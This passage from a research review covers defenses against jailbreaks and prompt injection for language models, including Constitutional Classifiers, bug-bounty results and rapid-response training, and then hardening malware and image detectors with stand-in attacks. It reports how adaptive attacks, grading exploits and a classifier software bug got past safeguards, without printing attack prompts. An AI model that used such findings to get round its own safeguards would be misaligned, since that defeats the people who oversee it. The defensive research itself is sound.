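| RPO | Adds a prompt optimized to resist jailbreaks | 98 |
| Circuit breakers | Changes the internal states behind harmful answers | 100 |
| StruQ | Trains on templated injections | 100 |
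| Meta-SecAlign | Trains on templated injections and preferred answers | 96 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Over 90 |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71 |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether an input distracts a model from a secret task | 100 |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with a different request and compares its actions | 95 |

The tests differed between defenses, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Static attacks had succeeded far less often than adaptive ones. On AgentDojo, they succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign.

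Some of the attackers had more access than they might have in practice. For example, the search against the filters used each detector's confidence score, which a real service could hide. Knowledge of the design seems to have mattered less than persistence, at least for MELON. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. A scenario counted as a human success if any participant broke it, so the typical participant may well have done worse than the search. The collective result is still relevant because a public service also faces many attackers, and the participants had only limited information about the systems they were attacking.

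Results for Meta-SecAlign show how much measured robustness depends on the attacker. Chen and colleagues' genetic search usually beat the defense on the same benchmark where adaptive attacks by He and colleagues rarely did. The two studies used different models and test cases, but a developer who had seen only the results from He and colleagues would have thought the defense worked well.

Optimized attacks have also defeated voice spoofing detectors. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2021) reports success rates of up to 93.57% against systems that combine such a detector with speaker recognition. The attacker had no access to the systems' internals.

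### Searching for attacks during training

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier ones in image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of weak or precomputed attacks also failed once attackers adapted. They say adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when it optimizes the attacks inside the training loop, as Mądry and colleagues did. Even then, the robustness covers only the kinds of attack that the training searched for.

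The loop plausibly matters because a model trained on a fixed set of attacks can learn a shortcut for recognizing them, and nothing in the training will expose that shortcut. A new search against the current model at every step can find attacks that get around whatever the model has just learned.

Later defenses against prompt injection mostly support this explanation. SecPO, which searched for new attacks throughout training, held up well against Nasr and colleagues' genetic search. But its larger version did nearly as well when trained on attacks borrowed from the smaller model. RETA also did well when trained on attacks generated against an undefended model, though it faced weaker attackers. Training on strong borrowed attacks may therefore sometimes be enough.

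Searching for attacks during training doesn't guarantee a robust defense either. Data Sentinel trained its detector with a min-max objective meant to prepare it for adaptive attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case they tried. R2D2's failure against past-tense requests fits the second half of the explanation, because rewording a sentence is very different from the GCG search R2D2 was trained on.

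SecPO's tests used only automated attackers. In Nasr and colleagues' subset, people succeeded even in the 31% of cases where the automated search failed. A low success rate for automated attacks therefore doesn't rule out a much higher one for people.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented defense in commercial use is a set of classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and a second checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through.

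They wanted to prevent *universal jailbreaks* rather than every jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons. Someone without training would need many answers to carry out a complicated process and couldn't tell which ones were wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally would help them much less than one that works reliably.

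The classifiers learn mainly from synthetic data, which Sharma and colleagues make as follows:

1. Write a "constitution," a list of the kinds of content that are allowed and forbidden. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is not.
2. Have a language model without safety training write requests and answers for each category.
3. Vary these by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes with several changes at once.
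4. Give a language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and have it generate further attacks.

Sharma and colleagues also add ordinary harmless text so that the classifiers don't block too much. More kinds of variation and more data generally made the classifiers more robust. They had first tried fine-tuning the guarded model itself on successful attacks, but the protection didn't carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to code.

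About 183 active participants in a bug bounty program spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to jailbreak a prototype defense. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

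Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it on synthetic jailbreaks, including some that used techniques left out of training. It blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations, a difference that could be due to chance in their sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The 95% figure comes from a static test, and the system tested was not the one that survived the bug bounty.

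People broke a guarded model soon afterward. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get one to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak. Their task was easier than a real attacker's, because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

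The bug bounty also exposed problems that no set of held-out prompts would have revealed. Participants earned many of the best scores by exploiting the grading, for instance by getting very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected details. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer.

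### The next version

More testing showed that the second classifier in the two-classifier design could miss a harmful answer whose meaning depended on the prompt, because it was given only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with one classifier that evaluates the prompt and answer together. This deals with disguises of this kind without needing examples of each.

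The final version of the system needs less compute. It uses a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the guarded model's activations, which the model produces anyway. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

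| System | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused (%) | Attempts by red-teamers | Serious vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073 | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038 | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036 | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050 | 198,000 | 1 |

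The savings are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the tests found so few serious vulnerabilities. If the final system were no more robust than the first, we would expect about four in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The attempts also weren't independent, and the questions and payments changed between some tests.

The red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the institute later found one for Constitutional Classifiers by automated search.

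### Is a defense that can be broken still worth having?

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could be broken, not how hard that was to do. A company can't tell from a success rate above 90%, achieved by an attacker with plenty of computing power, how many of its actual users could do the same. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can usefully stop unsophisticated attacks, but they argue that a defense isn't truly secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat it in a day.

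There is good evidence that defenses have made attacks take longer. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time for one model as for another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models, which may be the same comparison. The improvement is uneven, as jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Davies credits the developers' work on safeguards, since models' general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks.

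Seven hours would deter a curious user but not a determined group, and it would deter the curious user only until someone published a working jailbreak that others could copy. More elaborate attacks are harder to copy. AISI says that its automated search took months to develop and that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. AISI has withheld the code and some details. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people with less time and fewer queries, and this attack doesn't show that the classifiers fail to stop such people.

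Attackers also have to avoid being noticed. An automated search can trigger a classifier many thousands of times before it succeeds, so AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations as well as judging each one separately. AISI tested OpenAI's classifier from accounts exempt from bans, and an ordinary account would probably have lost access.

A defense that blocks only some requests can still stop an attacker who needs many answers. If someone had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, and the steps were independent, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that their classifiers could greatly reduce the help a non-expert gets, though they call it only an illustration. The steps aren't independent if one jailbreak works on all of them, and the attacker can try again after a failure.

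### Responding quickly to new jailbreaks

A defender can also accept that some attacks will get through and try to fix each weakness quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six jailbreak strategies on three language models. The defender sees one successful example of each strategy. A language model then writes up to 1,000 similar prompts per strategy, using other harmful requests, and the defender fine-tunes an input classifier on these and harmless prompts.

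This cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies more than 240-fold. It cut the rate more than 15-fold for variants the defender hadn't seen, such as a switch to a different cipher. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

When the defender trained on all the generated prompts, attacks of both kinds succeeded 1.3% of the time on average, compared with about 12% when it trained only on copies of the observed examples. The way the defender used the generated prompts also mattered, since filters that looked for particular patterns of characters worked well against attacks like the observed ones but much less well against the variants.

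The generated prompts stand in for the attacker's next attempts, so the defense may fail if the real attempts are different. Peng and colleagues fixed the variants in advance, and nobody revised an attack after seeing the updated classifier. They warn that attackers who know how the method works might design strategies to get around it. The defender can respond again, but the experiment doesn't show which side would win over many rounds.

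Some weaknesses also need more than new training data. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes flaws that government testers found in early versions of its classifiers. Anthropic patched some of them individually, but made a more fundamental change in response to one universal jailbreak.

Rapid response works only if the defender notices the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the defender can recognize harmful answers after the model has given them, even if not in time to stop them. The harm also has to build up slowly, because if a single answer could do serious damage, patching the system the next day would be too late.

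People can disagree about how serious a single jailbreak is. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a jailbreak. Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and still said that nobody had found a universal one for Mythos (Willison, 2026).

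## What makes a stand-in attack a good model of the real one?

Defenders would benefit from knowing how good a stand-in is before attackers find its weak points, but the results so far offer no simple rule. Training on edited feature vectors prepared PDF detectors fairly well for attacks on real files, but it did not help the Android detector MaMaDroid. To find out why, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared realistic attacks in three domains with unrealistic ones that ran up to 22,650 times faster.

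### Botnets, text and Windows malware

The simple stand-in attack worked best in botnet detection, where a classifier recognizes traffic from a network of hijacked computers. On one dataset, training on the stand-in raised robust accuracy against the realistic attack from 0% to 100%.

In text classification, training on the stand-in attack raised robust accuracy only from 11.56% to 19.2%, while training on the realistic attack raised it to 43.21%. The stand-in therefore gave about 24% of the improvement that the realistic attack did. For Windows malware, the stand-in raised robust accuracy from 76.25% to 76.83% and the realistic attack raised it to 95.24%, so the stand-in gave about 3% of the improvement.

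In principle, using more examples could make up for the low quality of attacks that are easy to generate. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried four times as many of these examples, but it didn't help in text or malware.

Realism doesn't explain the pattern either. Training on simple botnet examples gave full protection even though they broke rules that real traffic has to follow, while training on simple malware examples that followed the rules of their domain gave almost none.

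Dyrmishi and colleagues then compared the directions in which the two kinds of attack move an input. If *u* is the change that the unrealistic attack makes and *r* is the change that the realistic one makes, both written as lists of numbers, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,r)=\frac{u\cdot r}{\|u\|\,\|r\|}.$$

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two changes. As with circuit breakers, a value of 1 means both changes point the same way.

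The cosine similarity between the stand-in and real attacks was about 0.9 for botnet traffic, where the defense gave full protection. It was also about 0.9 for text, where most of the protection failed to carry over, so direction alone can't predict whether a defense will hold. Cosine similarity ignores size, so a tiny change and a huge one in the same direction score 1.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also consider how aggressive the attacks are, how much of the space their examples cover, and how far the features they change overlap. These suggestions are sensible, but the researchers made them after seeing the results. With four properties and only three domains, several explanations would fit equally well. The type of model and the method of hardening also differed between domains, and these differences, rather than the attacks, may explain some of the pattern.

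### A second look at Android malware

Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors, varying the model, the features and the training attack separately. Several of their results disagree with those of Dyrmishi and colleagues.

One of the two realistic attacks tested was the greedy method of Pierazzi and colleagues, which uses full knowledge of the detector. The other, EvadeDroid, uses no inside knowledge of it. Training a neural network on the greedy attack gave 63.6% robust accuracy against that attack but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA, an unrealistic attack that edits feature vectors, gave 59.3% against the greedy attack and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. A defender who expected the greedy attack would have lost about four points against it by training on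 JSMA instead, but would have gained about 48 points against EvadeDroid, which they didn't expect.

That network used the long list of Drebin features. But a network trained on EvadeDroid with RAMDA, a much shorter list, resisted both realistic attacks well. A linear detector trained on EvadeDroid had 31.7% robust accuracy against the greedy attack with RAMDA and 0.5% with Drebin.

Bostani and colleagues explain some of these results by counting how often each attack changes each feature. Protection carried over when the training attack and the new attack often changed the same features. A short feature list plausibly makes this more likely because the two attacks have fewer features on which to differ. The same stand-in can therefore be a good model of an attack for one detector and a poor one for another, even when both examine the same apps.

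They also found that training on a larger share of examples from the stand-in attack often made neural networks more robust, unlike in the text and malware tests of Dyrmishi and colleagues. For linear detectors, the extra examples considerably reduced ordinary accuracy. More examples are worth trying with a flexible model, but they may not help.

### Measuring the distance to the nearest example

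Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offer a more precise idea of similarity. They studied which *augmentations*, the random edits that developers apply to training images, help against corruptions such as blur and noise. This is much like choosing a stand-in attack, except that no attacker chose the corruptions.

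They represent each edit by its average effect on a network's internal features. They apply the edit to a set of images, subtract the features of the original images from those of the edited ones, and average the differences. If *f*(*a*) is the result for an augmentation *a* and *f*(*c*) the result for a corruption *c*, the *minimal sample distance* is

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\ \big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\| .$$

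*A* is a large sample of the augmentations used in training, and 𝔼 averages over random versions of the corruption. The distance is small if even one augmentation in the sample has nearly the same effect as the average corruption.

They use the nearest augmentation rather than the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over the picture, the error on impulse noise stayed low until that noise was almost gone from the mixture. The distance between the averages grew steadily as the share of impulse noise fell, so it was a poor predictor of the error.

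Mintun and colleagues then trained models on all 512 combinations of nine simple edits and tested them on 15 corruptions. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so models whose training came closer to a corruption generally made fewer mistakes on it. The measure worked poorly for brightness and failed to predict how AutoAugment, a published set of augmentations, would do against fog.

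The result makes some claims about unseen corruptions look weaker. Overlaid copies of a picture, each shifted slightly sideways, look like motion blur. If a model trained on such pictures but not on the output of the program that produces motion blur, researchers would still count the blur as unseen.

To see how much this mattered, Mintun and colleagues built a benchmark of 10 new corruptions that were as different as possible from those in ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark. An ordinary model's error was 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new benchmark. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, reduced the error to 49.3% on ImageNet-C but only to 56.6% on the new benchmark. All seven augmentation methods had higher error on the new benchmark than on ImageNet-C, by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points. Five models that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no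 such pattern, so the new corruptions weren't simply harder.

The best combination of augmentations still reduced error on the new corruptions to 48.3%. Broad sets of augmentations generally kept more of their benefit than narrow ones, probably because they were more likely to include something similar to a new corruption.

This agrees with the second bound of Dai and colleagues, except that the bound uses the largest distance an attacker can find, while Mintun and colleagues measure the distance to an average corruption. An adaptive attacker will look for the attack farthest from anything in training, so a small average distance is less reassuring against an attacker than against natural corruptions such as bad weather.

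### Five criteria for choosing a stand-in

Measuring a stand-in's similarity to the real attack requires a sample of the real attack. A defender without one needs other signs of a good stand-in, and the evidence suggests five candidates.

**A good stand-in's effect overlaps with the real attack's.** Mintun and colleagues' correlations support this criterion, as do the Android detectors that resisted a new attack when it changed familiar features. But in Dyrmishi and colleagues' text classifier, the simple and realistic attacks moved inputs in nearly the same direction, and protection still mostly failed to carry over. Overlap in direction isn't enough if the changes differ in size, or if the realistic attack produces kinds of inputs that the simple one never does.

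**Respect for what the attacker must preserve.** Tong and colleagues made feature-space training much more effective for two PDF detectors by holding conserved features fixed. The evidence against the criterion comes from Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, who hardened a network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs. They tested it against three attacks that keep a program working:

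- Displacement moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing.
- In-place replacement rewrites instructions without moving them.
- Kreuk appends carefully chosen bytes to the end of the file.

One of the stand-ins changes whichever bytes most influence the detector, even if the program no longer runs. Training the detector on these broken files lowered the success rates of the three attacks by 26, 16 and 36 percentage points.

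The training also lowered the detector's detection rate for unmodified malware from 96% to 86%, at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless files. Training on any one of the three working attacks, with small changes, left the rate at 90% or higher. Bostani and colleagues found a similar pattern in a linear detector that used RAMDA. Its F1 score fell from 71.3 to 51.8 after training on an unrealistic gradient attack but only to 70.9 after training on the realistic greedy attack.

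Training on examples that a real attacker could not produce may hurt ordinary accuracy more than robustness. Such examples can still teach a detector which features not to trust, but they may also overlap with harmless files and make the two classes harder to tell apart.

**Coverage of strategies.** Variety helped when He and colleagues rewarded their training attacker for unfamiliar prompt injections. Variety also seems to explain why McFadden and colleagues got better protection by training with REPLICANT, which tries many combinations of code fragments, than with a greedy attack that reuses a few.

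But that protection almost disappeared when the attacker gained fragments that the defender didn't have, so trying many combinations of known fragments does little to prepare a detector for new ones.

Lucas and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence that the strength of a stand-in attack's search matters, because they trained on the same kind of edit, displacement, with and without a search for versions that fool the detector. Displacement succeeded 90% of the time against the original detector. Training on random displacements lowered the success rate to 78%, while training on displacements chosen to fool the detector lowered it to 13%. Choosing them took at most 20% longer.

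The search used for training didn't have to be as thorough as the one in the test attacks, which made up to 200 passes through each file. Training on displacements from a single pass lowered the attacks' success rate to 30%, and training on displacements from ten passes lowered it to 9%.

But stronger training attacks aren't always better. Bostani and colleagues compared JSMA with PGD, the gradient search that Mądry and colleagues use. PGD can produce examples that the detector misclassifies with more confidence, yet in one set of comparisons, half of the detectors trained on JSMA (120 of 240) were more robust to realistic attacks than those trained on PGD.

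Larger changes can even make the detector worse. When Lucas and colleagues included Kreuk attacks that added up to 5% to a file's size in training, the detection rate for unmodified malware fell from 96% to 17%. A sensible stand-in is a search that is guided by the detector's weaknesses but makes fairly small changes.

One sign of a good stand-in is that it leaves the same trace as real attacks, and that attackers can't easily remove this trace. Copied speech and blended faces worked as stand-ins because many forgery systems left the same vocoder traces or seams. This criterion is attractive because a defender can apply it without the attacker's whole system.

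It is hard to know whether a trace will be hard for attackers to remove. Conserved features in PDFs looked like such a trace until an attack hid them from PDFRate without removing anything. The versions of PDFRate trained on feature edits still caught nearly all of those files by using other evidence. A detector can benefit from a durable trace but is safer if it doesn't depend on one.

Of the five criteria, overlap comes closest to explaining why protection carries over. The other four are mostly ways to make overlap more likely when the real attack isn't available. Variety spreads the training examples more widely, and a guided search puts more of them where the model is weak. Respecting the attacker's constraints avoids wasting examples on files nobody can build. A shared trace is a kind of overlap that the defender creates deliberately by using the same final step as the forger.

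No one has shown how to combine the criteria into a score that predicts protection in a new domain, so a defender still has to test the trained defense.

### A test that a defender could run

The following procedure combines the most useful parts of these studies:

1. Train three copies of the same model. Leave one unhardened, harden one with the stand-in, and harden one with a real attack.
2. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, and set each copy's threshold on harmless inputs before running any attack.
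3. Keep whole attack families out of training. Use some of them to choose settings and save the rest for the final test.
4. Test on inputs and attacks that appeared after the training data was collected.
5. Give attackers the finished model and let them redesign their attacks around it.

A real attack may be too slow to use at full strength in training. Lucas and colleagues estimated that one pass through their training data with full-strength in-place replacement would take about 31 years on a single worker. They cut this to between one and ten days by limiting the attack's search to a few iterations, making the code faster and using more than 140 workers. Their detectors gained most of their robustness in the first fifth of training, so a short run with a weakened version of the real attack can give a useful baseline.

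Comparisons between different models or attacks should also allow for how robust each model was to begin with. Bostani and colleagues measure the gain as a share of what was possible:

$$\text{relative gain}=100\times\frac{R_{\text{hardened}}-R_{\text{unhardened}}}{100-R_{\text{unhardened}}}.$$

*R* is robust accuracy in percent. For the Windows malware detector of Dyrmishi and colleagues, the relative gain is 2.4% from training on the simple attack and 80% from training on the realistic one. After training on the simple attack, the detector's robust accuracy was 76.83%, but it had nearly all of that before the training.

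Even training on the real attack can leave a detector vulnerable. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) tested MalGuise, an attack on Windows malware detectors, against three detectors that had trained on MalGuise's output. The attack still succeeded between 51% and 83% of the time. If training on a stand-in protected the detectors equally well, the stand-in would be a good model of MalGuise, but the attack would still succeed more than half the time.

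False alarms have to be measured early in the procedure because a detector can look robust just by flagging more files of every kind. In the same study, one version of a separate detector for files altered by MalGuise caught almost all of them, but it also flagged more than half of harmless programs. The organizers of the Android competition that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe applied their 1% limit on false alarms before measuring robustness. Lucas and colleagues used a stricter limit of 0.1% and recalculated the threshold for every hardened model.

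For the third step, attack names aren't enough to show which attacks belong together. Patch Gaussian's noise, for example, turned out to resemble glass blur, a corruption that shuffles nearby pixels. Mintun and colleagues recommend treating similar edits with the same care as identical ones and keeping separate, dissimilar groups for tuning and the final test. A defender can form the groups with their distance measure, but it sometimes misjudges similarity, so it makes sense to look at the examples too.

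Testing on later data can change the results a lot. McFadden and colleagues ran REPLICANT against unhardened detectors with malware of different ages. It succeeded 70.0% of the time with malware from the same year as the training data, and 78.7%, 89.4% and 95.4% of the time with malware from one, two and three years later. The attack used the same set of edits for every year, so testing only on malware from the training year would have made the detectors look safer than they were.

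New malware is also harder to detect even when it isn't disguised. To account for this, McFadden and colleagues attacked only files that every detector had caught in their original form. A defender should also report the files missed before the attack, since they get through whether or not they are disguised.

An attacker without full knowledge of the model can be more dangerous than one with it. Neural networks that Bostani and colleagues trained on gradient attacks usually did worse against EvadeDroid than against the greedy attack, even though only the greedy attack had access to their internals. EvadeDroid makes different changes to an app, and these mattered more than knowledge of the detector. The final step should therefore include attackers with different tools as well as different levels of access, and let them make edits that aren't on the defender's list.

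Repeating the whole test with several trained copies is also worthwhile. One of Bostani and colleagues' decision trees had 58.1% robust accuracy when training allowed 50 feature changes, 18.8% with 55, and 49.2% with 60. When results vary this much, a lucky training run can make a stand-in look better than it is. McFadden and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, which shows how much of a difference is likely to be chance.

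The defender can then use the pattern of failures to decide what to fix. If the model trained on the real attack does much better than the one trained on the stand-in, the stand-in is missing something the real attack does. If both resist the real attack but fail against the held-out families, the training attacks are too narrow. If even the model trained on the real attack can't resist it, a better stand-in probably won't help much, and the defender should look at the model or its features instead.
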